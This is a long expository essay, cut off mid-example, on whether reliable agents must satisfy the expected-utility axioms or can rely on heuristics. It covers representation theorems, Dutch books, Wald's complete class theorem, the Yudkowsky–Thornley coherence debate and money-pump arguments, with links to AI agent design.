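# Must reliable agents be consistent, or are simple heuristics enough?

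## What consistency, robustness and heuristics mean

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that selects among actions, ought to choose. Its standard account, expected utility theory, sets a few conditions on how an agent's preferences and beliefs should fit together. People often break those conditions and still manage their lives, largely by using rules of thumb. So for some seventy years, researchers have disagreed about whether reliable action requires consistency across situations or whether simple rules are enough. The question matters more in practice now that companies are building AI systems that act on their own in situations nobody planned for.

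A fixed rule is enough for a household thermostat. It switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on what happened before. This isn't a fault, because the gap between the thresholds keeps the boiler from starting and stopping every minute. The rule works because the designer knew the one quantity to measure, the two available actions and roughly every situation the device would meet. No one has such complete knowledge of what a general-purpose assistant, human or artificial, will face. Suppose an assistant books travel under two sensible rules, save time and save money. On Monday it pays £100 extra to save an hour. On Tuesday it accepts an hour's delay to save £20. Each booking looked reasonable by itself, but over the two days its employer has gained no time and lost £80. Another rule might fix this case, but somebody would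 still have to foresee other cases where the rules conflict.

### Preferences, credences and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or choice-worthy. Utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. A ranking fixes only the order of these numbers, so decision theorists use lotteries to work out the distances between them. Suppose a traveller ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest, and is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so utilities of 1, 4 and 5 describe the traveller's preferences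 equally well.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) treated probability as a personal degree of belief and allowed that two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ in their confidence. Coherent credences obey the axioms of probability, so a person's credence in rain and credence in no rain add up to 1.

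The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an action f,

EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, P(s) is the agent's credence in a state, and u(f(s)) is the utility of what f brings about in that state. Savage's own illustration is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The acts and outcomes below are Savage's, while the utilities in brackets are merely illustrative.

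| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed (7) | five-egg omelet (8) |

If the cook's credence that the egg is rotten is 0.1, the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0, compared with 8.8 for the saucer and 7.1 for throwing the egg away. At a credence of 0.2, the figures are 8.0, 8.6 and 7.2, so the saucer is the best option. The cook should switch from the bowl to the saucer when the credence passes one in eight.

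### The four axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published axioms for preferences over lotteries. If an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, one can assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Below, A ≼ B means that the agent likes B at least as much as A, A ~ B means that the agent is indifferent between them, and {pA, (1−p)B} is a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

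- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. For all A and B, A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
- Transitivity: comparisons carry over along a chain. If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Independence: mixing the same third option, at the same odds, into two alternatives leaves their order unchanged. If A ≼ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C} for every C and every p from 0 to 1.
- Continuity: an option ranked between two others is exactly as good as some lottery over those two. If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B.

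Each of the four axioms has critics. Whether completeness holds depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just choices, an agent that has to pick something satisfies it automatically. If they are judgements, it is hard to see why everyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. An agent may have a preferential gap between these options, meaning that it prefers neither and still wouldn't if one got slightly better. If it were indifferent, a slight improvement would create a preference. Transitivity can fail when a buyer compares one pair of cars by speed, another by safety and a third by beauty. Many people seem to reject continuity, because they think no gamble between death and $10 is worth taking, yet they would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

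The most famous counterexample to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. It uses a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one lottery pays $2,400 on every ticket, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the sure $2,400. In the second choice, those 66 tickets pay nothing in either lottery, which leaves 34 tickets paying $2,400 against 33 paying $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the larger prize. Both lotteries changed in the same way, so under independence their preference should have stayed the same. Savage himself gave inconsistent answers when Allais tried the problem on him in Paris, and according to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, he revised them until they agreed. Savage used the axioms like logic, to police his own decisions, but others see nothing in the original answers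 to correct.

### Four properties that come apart

Coherent preferences, in the sense of these axioms, are easily confused with coherent beliefs, with behaving the same way in equivalent situations, and with robustness, which is continued good performance when the task, the environment or an opponent changes. Part of the confusion comes from the word "coherence". Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, found that psychologists had broadened its meaning from the fit among a person's judgements to conformity with rational norms in general, including a willingness to trade any good against any other. Someone who would not give up any safety for any sum of money does not meet that last norm. Her preferences may still be complete and transitive, but they violate the continuity axiom.

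An agent can have any one of these four properties without the other three. Suppose a gambler has two rankings of all lotteries with stated odds, a cautious one he uses before dinner and a reckless one he uses after. Each ranking satisfies the axioms, but he chooses differently at the same table depending on the hour. He also gives a horse a 0.6 chance of winning and a 0.6 chance of losing, and he goes broke when the casino changes its rules. Now suppose a weather forecaster has credences that always add up, but prefers the coast to the hills, the hills to the city, and the city to the coast. She also picks whichever of two restaurants a friend names first, and her forecasts fail when she moves to another climate.

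Sameness of behaviour is the easiest of the four to build. A lookup table can choose apple over banana, banana over cherry and cherry over apple, however the question is worded and whenever it is asked. Those choices are circular. The table can also give a probability of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain every day of the year, although the two should add up to 1, and it can't handle plums because it has no entry for them. Cheap robot vacuum cleaners that turn in a random direction when they hit something have robustness without the other three properties. Such a machine cleans rooms of most shapes and carries on after somebody moves the sofa. But it may turn left in a corner one day and right in the same corner the next, its turns reveal no ranking of directions, and it has no credences.

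Science can also succeed without coherence. Binmore points out that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, but physicists keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain. As an example of the reverse, he describes a roulette player who feels lucky and bets in perfect accord with Savage's axioms but uses the wrong probabilities, which is possible because the axioms don't require credences to match the facts.

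### Heuristics and satisficing

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, gives the example of a politician who wants the shortest tour of America's fifty largest cities. There are about 3 × 10⁶² possible routes, far too many for any computer to check one by one. The nearest-neighbour heuristic is to go each time to the closest city not yet visited. It ignores every distance except those from the current city, and the tour it produces is usable but seldom the shortest.

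In his Nobel lecture, Herbert Simon (1978) traced his interest in such rules to the playgrounds of Milwaukee. In the mid-1930s, two agencies ran them jointly and quarrelled over how to divide money between upkeep and play supervision. Under textbook economics, they should have balanced the marginal return on each, but they could not because nobody had a measure of what upkeep or supervision produced. Simon proposed satisficing as an alternative to finding the best option. The decision maker sets an aspiration for how good an option should be, searches, and takes the first that meets it. A homeowner who satisfices might decide to accept the first offer of at least £300,000. To optimise, she would have to estimate what each further week of waiting costs and what it is likely to bring. The aspiration rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce.

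Simon said that one can satisfice by finding either the best solution for a simplified world or a good enough solution for a more realistic one, and he thought neither approach superior in general. In their work on factory planning, he and his colleagues took the first approach. They assumed that all costs were quadratic, which reduced a difficult scheduling problem to a linear rule that needed only the expected value of future sales. The rule was optimal for the assumed costs but at best satisfactory for a real factory. By that standard, a careful expected-utility calculation over a simplified model is also a way of satisficing.

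### Savage's small worlds

Savage had come close to the same thought. In his theory an agent makes a single decision, a plan that covers every contingency, and he summed up this attitude in the proverb "Look before you leap". He contrasted it with another proverb, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Taken to the limit, looking before leaping would mean choosing a policy for one's whole life now, in the light of every possible state of the world. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. Chess allows roughly 10¹²⁰ different games. But people can confine their attention to a small world, a decision problem such as the omelet, where they know the possible states, options and consequences in advance, and look before they leap there.

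Choosing a small world is a matter of judgement, and Savage admitted that he could not state criteria for it. In his example, a man named Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. On the simplest analysis Jones compares three certain enjoyments, but in the larger world each of them is a gamble. The convertible is worth its fragility only if his holiday in a warm part of the country goes ahead, either car is a mistake if illness is about to drain the family's savings, and inflation would make almost any durable goods better than cash.

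Writers disagree about how tightly this confines the theory. Binmore holds that it is reasonable to demand consistency only where an agent can examine the implications of everything she might later learn and adjust her gut feelings until they are consistent. The abstract of *Making decisions in large worlds* describes a large world as one with bridges that nobody can cross before coming to them. Gigerenzer defines small worlds more narrowly, as situations of risk, such as lotteries, where the probabilities are known. Savage's own account is broader. He meant his theory for people who have only their own credences to go on, and he treated small worlds as their way of coping with the large one. On his reading, an ordinary purchase can count as a small world if the buyer leaves out nothing that matters.

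### Two opposed views

Agent foundations is a research field that asks, largely through mathematics, what capable agents must be like. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list decision theory among the topics that bear on the design of highly reliable agents. Researchers in this tradition hold that heuristics are enough in narrow, known domains but that general agents must be coherent. Yudkowsky (2017) makes a well-known argument for this view in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, rejects the argument but sets it out in three steps. First, theorems are supposed to show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies, which are worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none, unless it acts as an expected-utility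 maximiser would. Second, sufficiently advanced artificial agents will avoid such strategies. Third, they will therefore be coherent. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the same reasoning as a surprisingly simple way to predict how very capable AI systems will behave. The travel assistant that lost £80 for nothing is a small example of the problem, and an agent that handles more kinds of trade-off has more ways to incur such losses.

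By contrast, Gigerenzer and like-minded psychologists argue that coherence is attainable only in small worlds and that heuristics are what works in open ones. One reason is the number of comparisons coherence requires. Ranking the ten websites that existed in 1992 took 45 comparisons. By 2016 there were over a billion sites, and checking that a user's preferences among them were complete would have taken on the order of 10¹⁸ comparisons. Uncertainty is the deeper obstacle, because an agent can't assign credences to possible states that nobody can list. Gigerenzer therefore judges a rule by how well it fits its environment, a standard he calls ecological rationality, and by results such as accurate prediction.

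Some of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different things. Simon separated theories of how to decide from theories of what to decide, and an agent that decides by rule of thumb may still make choices that fit the axioms. But it is still a factual question whether agents that succeed across many unforeseen situations turn out to be coherent. A proof that success over a wide enough range of tasks requires coherence would favour the agent-foundations view, provided that real agents meet the proof's assumptions. Showing that an incoherent agent can lose money counts for less if the agent would never meet the ruinous trades, or would soon learn to refuse them. Prediction contests can test heuristics and more elaborate methods on the same new cases, and the important result is whether the heuristics keep their advantage outside the environments that suit them.

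Records of whether inconsistency harms people and animals bear on the question more directly, though gaps in them are hard to interpret. Gigerenzer himself warns against treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there is none. With AI systems, researchers can word the same problem in many ways, compare narrow systems with general ones, and check whether the more consistent systems are also more reliable when conditions change. Even a strong correlation would not show whether consistency makes systems reliable or whether greater ability produces both.

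## What theorems prove about coherent preferences and beliefs

The case that capable agents must be coherent rests mainly on four mathematical results, which economists, statisticians and philosophers worked out between the 1920s and the 1950s. All four connect some standard of good choice with probabilities or utilities, but they start from different assumptions, and only two involve losses.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility scale

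If preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, the options can be numbered from worst to best. But these numbers represent only the order, so averaging them is meaningless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one pair of options has utilities of 2 and 4, which average 3, and another has utilities of 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the ranking the same but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

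Von Neumann and Morgenstern included lotteries among the options, which gave them numbers that can be averaged. Suppose the traveller, who finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 0.75 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, also finds Dublin as good as a 0.4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. She is then offered a coin toss between Bangkok and Dublin. Under independence, replacing each city with the lottery she finds equally good doesn't change how much the toss is worth to her. After both replacements, she has a 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.575 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. So she should prefer a 0.6 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, to the toss.

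The general proof works the same way. Completeness and transitivity ensure that the agent can compare any two lotteries and that its preferences never form a cycle. Continuity guarantees that for every outcome, there is a lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the agent values equally. Independence lets us replace each outcome with its matching lottery, so any lottery reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, on a scale where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has 1.

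Under the theorem, an agent satisfies the four axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function represents its preferences. Telling an agent to maximise expected utility therefore adds nothing to telling it to satisfy the axioms. An agent that satisfies them already maximises expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything, and no such utility function exists for an agent that violates them. The theorem does not cover what happens to agents that violate the axioms, since it does not model trades, rivals or losses. It also takes probabilities as given, like those of a roulette wheel, and places no restriction on which outcomes the agent values.

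### Savage's credences

Savage's theorem does not take probabilities as given. His agent chooses among acts, such as breaking the sixth egg into the bowl, and his axioms concern only its preferences among them. The theorem derives a credence for each event and a utility for each outcome from those preferences. Its central axiom, the sure-thing principle, resembles independence: if two acts have the same result in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them. Another axiom requires that someone who would rather win $10 if it rains than if the home team wins have the same preference when the prize is $1,000. Savage takes this preference as a sign that she thinks rain is more likely. To get exact probabilities from such comparisons, he also assumes that the agent can divide the world into events as finely as necessary, for example by considering longer and longer runs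 of coin tosses.

These assumptions are demanding. The agent has to rank even impossible acts, such as one that yields a six-egg omelet whether or not the sixth egg is rotten. A prize must also be worth the same to the agent in every state. Suppose a street vendor is indifferent between winning $10 if it rains and winning $10 if it stays dry. Savage's method gives her a credence of 1/2 in rain. But if money is worth twice as much to her on rainy days, her credence in rain is 1/3, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. Her choices fit both descriptions, so we can't tell from them alone which is right.

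This theorem and von Neumann and Morgenstern's are both representation theorems, which prove that preferences meeting certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls such theorems the source of the most compelling arguments for expected utility, because they derive it from minimal and plausible constraints. This is a good argument for someone who finds the axioms plausible, but it gives an agent that doesn't already accept them no reason to do so.

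### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and also 0.6 in no rain. The agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells the agent both tickets, the agent spends $1.20, gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the two tickets from the agent for 80 cents and collect $1.

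By the theorem, if credences break any basic axiom of probability, some set of bets at the matching prices guarantees a loss. The axioms are that no credence is negative, that tautologies have a credence of 1, and that the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the two credences when A and B exclude each other. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955. If the credences satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that the argument needs the converse because, if coherent agents were just as exposed, avoiding Dutch books would be no reason to be coherent.

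The same kind of argument applies to conditional credences. In an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an agent's prices imply a credence of 0.6 in one event (say, rain), 0.7 in a second event if the first happens (say, a late train), and 0.2 in both. The credence in both should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A bookmaker sells the agent ten tickets on rain for $6 and ten on a late train for $7, with the $7 refunded if it stays dry, and buys ten tickets on both events from the agent for $2. Each winning ticket pays $1. The agent loses $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the train is late.

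All this assumes that an agent will both buy and sell bets at the price set by its credence. Even then, the agent is sure to lose only if someone offers the bets and the agent takes them. If the bookmaker in the first example had bought the two tickets instead of selling them, the agent would have made a sure 20 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". He shows that it threatens to undermine the original argument unless we assume that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones.

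Coherence can also conflict with good judgement about evidence. Suppose someone has no idea whether a difficult logical truth is true. On the stricter versions of the axioms, any credence below 1 exposes her to a sure loss, yet a credence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than certainty. The theorem also covers only beliefs, so an agent with coherent credences can still have circular preferences.

### The complete class theorem

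The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument needs, because it does connect expected utility with dominated strategies. Suppose the street vendor must decide in the morning what to stock, and that these are her utilities:

| Stock | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 10 | 0 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 10 |
| Some of each | 4 | 4 |

Stocking some of each is a dominated strategy, because it has a utility of 4, while tossing a coin between umbrellas and ice cream would give her 5 on average in either weather. No credence in rain can justify it either. If her credence in rain is p, umbrellas have an expected utility of 10p and ice cream has 10(1 − p), and the larger of the two is always at least 5. If the mixed stock had a utility of 6 instead, no coin toss would beat it in both kinds of weather, and it would be the best choice for any credence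 in rain from 0.4 to 0.6.

The theorem also covers policies that respond to evidence. Suppose the vendor hears a forecast that is right four times in five, on rainy and dry days alike. She stocks umbrellas after a wet forecast and some of each after a dry one. This averages 9.2 on rainy days and 4.8 on dry days, and no other policy does better on one kind of day without doing worse on the other. It is also the best policy for someone who starts with a credence of 0.8 in rain and updates by Bayes' rule. A dry forecast lowers that credence to 0.5, where stocking some of each is best. The vendor can follow this policy without knowing anything about probability.

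We can prove this geometrically by plotting every policy as a point, with its average result in rain on one axis and in dry weather on the other. Because the vendor may toss coins to choose between policies, the points fill a region without dents. An undominated policy lies on the upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the odds of rain at which the policy is best. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved a general version under weak conditions: if a decision rule is not optimal for any prior credences, some rule that is optimal for a prior does at least as well in every state.

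The theorem does not guarantee that those credences are accurate. A vendor who stocks only umbrellas in a desert is undominated, because no other stock would serve her as well on a rainy day, but she is unreliable because she fails nearly every day. The theorem also assumes a table that already gives a single number for each result, and most of the later dispute is about where those numbers come from.

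### Yudkowsky's family of theorems

Yudkowsky sees these results as part of a large family of theorems about the same mathematical structure. To him, each shows in a different way that if an agent isn't throwing away things it wants, it can be viewed as having consistent utilities and probabilities. He knows of no alternative to expected utility with comparable support.

Yudkowsky argues mostly by example. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with one orange and five apples, three fewer apples than she started with, and no single relative price of apples and oranges fits all three trades. In another example, a hospital administrator cares only about the number of lives he saves. If he spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one person but refuses $100,000 for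 a dialysis machine that would save three, he could move the money and save more people. When no such move would save more people, his decisions fit a single price per life, even if he would never name one. Yudkowsky notes that this holds only roughly when some items are large compared with the budget.

A third example shows how the preferences in Allais's problem can lose someone money. Someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a coin toss in front, where heads pays nothing. Before the toss, he pays a penny to turn a switch from the safe gamble to the risky one. If the coin lands tails, he pays another penny to turn it back.

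In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes these examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. For the claim that agents must weigh utilities by probabilities, he refers readers to Wald's theorem, which he says he doesn't know how to demonstrate simply. He also grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but argues that people couldn't spot a much more powerful machine's remaining mistakes, so it would look coherent to them anyway.

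### Thornley's objection and the replies

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that no theorem in the family establishes the first step of the coherence argument, that agents are liable to follow dominated strategies unless they maximise expected utility. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey don't involve dominated strategies. Neither does Richard Cox's theorem, which shows that degrees of belief meeting certain conditions must behave like probabilities. Dutch book arguments involve losses but constrain only degrees of belief. The complete class theorem involves dominated strategies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

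The street vendor example shows why this last assumption matters. Suppose she has a preferential gap between a good day's trade and a long evening with her children. Then no single number can represent how well a day went for her. Without those numbers, we can't plot the points or draw the line whose slope represents her credence. The proof therefore doesn't apply to her, and it gives no reason to think that she wastes anything. Thornley also argues that such an agent can avoid dominated strategies by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

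Some replies were about terminology. Several commenters pointed out that every theorem has assumptions, and one compared the title to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Kenneth Arrow's theorem has conditions. Thornley was content to let people use "coherence theorem" however they liked, since their usage would not make the claim about dominated strategies any truer. He is right about that, though the commenters had reason to find the title misleading.

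Another commenter proposed a way to prove the missing theorem. Circular trades would leave intransitive agents worse off, a trader could complete such a circle by swapping goods that the agent can't compare, and the complete class theorem would supply the rest of the proof. Thornley replied that circular trades rule out only circular preferences. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C, violates transitivity without having circular preferences. The agent also need not agree to the swaps. The proposed theorem therefore depends on how agents with gaps behave when they trade, which the complete class theorem does not address.

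The commenter then objected that a rock isn't dominated either, because it has no preferences, and asked for a powerful agent that was incoherent but undominated. Thornley answered that one can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. He proposed instead an arbitrarily powerful agent with a preferential gap between two options. The commenter wanted to see what such an agent would do, and the two never agreed on an example. Others thought a gap or two would hardly matter, since the agent would still behave almost exactly like a maximiser. That is true of one trivial gap, but Thornley pointed out that an agent could have any number of gaps.

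A more constructive suggestion was to replace the single utility function with a set of them. Thornley's example of a gap is between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose one function gives the egg 10 and the album 8, while another gives the egg 8 and the album 10. The agent prefers one thing to another only when both functions rank it higher. Adding a dollar to the egg might raise its scores to 10.01 and 8.01, but the functions still rank the two items differently, so the gap remains. Thornley thought this conjecture roughly matched a theorem already in the literature. Using a set of functions keeps most of the structure of expected utility for agents that satisfy the other axioms, but it loses much of the predictive power, because the agent may choose either option when the functions rank them differently.

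### A theorem without trades

In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell tried to show that coherence matters even if nobody is trying to exploit the agent. Their agent moves from state to state, every move has a predictable result, and only the final state has value. They prove that some policies are not optimal for any values of the final states, except in the trivial case where all final states are equally good.

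The simplest such policy is to stay put in a world where the agent can always go anywhere. If it stays in Paris when it could go to Rome, Paris must be at least as good as Rome, and if it would also have stayed in Rome, the two must be equally good. The same holds for every pair of cities, so staying put is the best policy only if all cities are equally good. For other policies, the proof works backwards from the final moment and gives each earlier state the value of the best final state reachable from it. If the policy chooses A over B from one state and B over A from another at the same moment, A and B must have equal value, and so must the final states they lead to. When a chain of these equalities links every final state, they must all have the same value, which is the trivial case. If the policy is only nearly optimal, the values must still be nearly equal.

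This is a real theorem, and it answers the objection that coherence matters only to people who meet clever traders. It does less to answer Thornley, because Wentworth and Lorell infer preferences from choices. Suppose an agent keeps the egg when it could have the album, and keeps the album when it could have the egg plus a dollar. Offered the egg with or without the dollar, it takes the dollar. These choices are all optimal only if the three outcomes have equal value, so the agent is incoherent by the theorem's standard. But if it has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, it has never ended up with anything it likes less than another outcome it could have had. The theorem shows that the agent's choices don't fit a single ranking, which is a weaker criticism than showing that it gave up something it preferred.

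The toy world also contains no uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof would fail if the agent were unsure which state it was in, and they regard deriving credences along with values as a further problem. Their result therefore concerns the consistency of goals, not beliefs. Commenters on the post objected that the result assumes an agent with utilities over outcomes.

### When any behaviour maximises utility

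Valuing only the final state is essential to that proof. If the agent could also receive rewards along the way, Wentworth and Lorell note, every policy would be optimal for some set of rewards. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had already made this point in a general form. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, lets utility range over whole histories, meaning everything that happens and everything the agent does. Take any agent, however foolish, and define

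U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the agent would take at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

The agent is certain to get a utility of 1 by acting as it does, and no other behaviour could get it more. Preferences that follow the expected value of U also satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The man with the switch therefore can't be criticised as incoherent, because a history in which he pays two pennies to end up where he started has a utility of 1, and one in which he keeps his pennies has a utility of 0.

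Shah disputed the inference from these theorems that AI systems will pursue goals in the world. The mathematics of his argument has held up well. Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), found him broadly correct, though he thought the issue more complex. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates the construction and argues that coherence arguments still imply that agents face pressure to pursue goals.

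Coherence rules out a behaviour only if we limit what utility may depend on. Suppose it may depend only on the final position of the switch and the final amount of money, and that the man prefers more money to less. After paying twice, he is two cents poorer and the switch is back where it started, so paying lowers his utility under every permitted function. If utility may also depend on how many times he turns the switch, or if he doesn't care about money, coherence no longer rules out paying twice.

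Even with these limits, an observer may need to watch an agent in more than one situation. In the world Wentworth and Lorell describe, whatever an agent does in a single run is optimal for values that rank its final state highest. Only its choices from other starting points can contradict that ranking.

Some of Thornley's commenters held that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, so it doesn't matter what an agent really prefers. Thornley answered with an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If the agent cares about flavours, it is wasting money and has a reason to change, but if it cares about sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. To predict whether it will stop trading, an observer must first work out which of the two it cares about.

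No single limit on what counts as an outcome suits every agent. If only final states count, a walk round the park is irrational because the walker ends up back home with tired legs, but if whole histories count, no behaviour is ruled out. For AI systems, training may supply a suitable limit. Developers often reward a system for results, such as winning a game or writing code that passes its tests, and a system that used up resources only to return to where it started would tend to score worse. This is a good reason to expect some consistency about those results, but it is a prediction about training that the axioms alone don't imply.

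## Whether inconsistent agents can be exploited

The representation theorems don't describe what happens to agents that violate their axioms. Philosophers have tried to fill this gap with money pumps, which are series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leave it paying for what it could have kept for free. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), tries to build one against violations of each of the four axioms. These arguments are thought experiments, so they can succeed without anyone losing real money, but they need premises about how a sensible agent handles a series of choices. Most of the criticism concerns those premises.

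### Circular preferences and foresight

In Gustafsson's opening example, set in 1955, a dean can offer a job candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth more to her than $500. But she prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 is worth more to her than the higher rank. She starts with A. She pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her C again.

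The scheme works only if she doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance and, for simplicity, that only the swap from B back to A costs money. She can then use backward induction, which means predicting her last choice and using that prediction to make the earlier ones. If she held B, she would pay for A, so accepting B would leave her with A less $20. She likes C better than that, so she would keep C. She can safely swap A for C at the start and leave with a contract she prefers to her original one, having paid nothing. The dean could still trap her by hiding his later offers, but then the loss could be due to her ignorance rather than her preferences.

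Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe an older money pump that works even on agents who look ahead. The exploiter makes up to three offers, repeating any that the agent refuses, and backward induction leads the agent to accept every one. But this reasoning requires her to trust that she would choose rationally at points she could reach only by making a mistake, and having just made one mistake would give her some reason to expect another.

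Their own Upfront Money Pump avoids the problem. The dean first asks for $20 to end the discussion and leave the candidate with A. If she refuses, he offers B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that too, he offers C in exchange for A. Accepting any offer ends the negotiation. At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. Refusing B would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B. Refusing to pay the $20 would then leave her with B, and she prefers A less $20 to B, so she pays. Yet she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

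She never needs to trust her judgement after a mistake. Suppose that refusing to pay the $20 would be rational. She would then still be thinking clearly when the dean offered B. If refusing B were also rational, she would still be thinking clearly when he offered C, and would take it. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B would be irrational, and she would accept it. Since she would rather pay $20 than end up with B, refusing to pay would be irrational too.

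The exploiter can also make the loss as large as he likes. If he adds enough rounds, with each offer costing a cent more than the one after it, he can get the candidate to pay $1,000,000.02 at the outset to keep A. This assumes that she would have the same circular preferences among the contracts if she were a million dollars poorer.

### What the pump assumes

Gustafsson sets out his premises explicitly. In plain terms, the argument against circular preferences needs the following:

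- Someone who prefers one option to another would give up at least some small amount to get it.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- A rational agent uses backward induction, at least at points it can reach without acting irrationally.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Past choices and lost opportunities are irrelevant. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
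- If some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational in every situation.
- The sequence of offers is possible.

Gustafsson also has to restrict how an agent may describe outcomes. Otherwise the candidate could say that she prefers A to B, but prefers B to "A after paying for what I could have kept". Shah's construction showed that descriptions this detailed can make any behaviour count as consistent. Gustafsson's rule is to treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Suppose a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but would go mountaineering rather than stay at home, because staying would then be cowardly. His preferences need not be circular under this rule. He may reasonably care about being a coward, so staying at home when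 the alternative is mountaineering can count as a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative is Rome. Gustafsson doesn't think anyone may reasonably care, for its own sake, about having missed a chance to keep something for free. The coherence axioms don't include this judgement about which concerns are reasonable.

Transitivity also rules out some patterns that contain no full circle of preferences. Take a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but who can tell three from one and likes three better. She is indifferent between neighbouring cups. Gustafsson gets a circle out of her by moving from cups to gambles, which here depend on the roll of a die:

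| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Y | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
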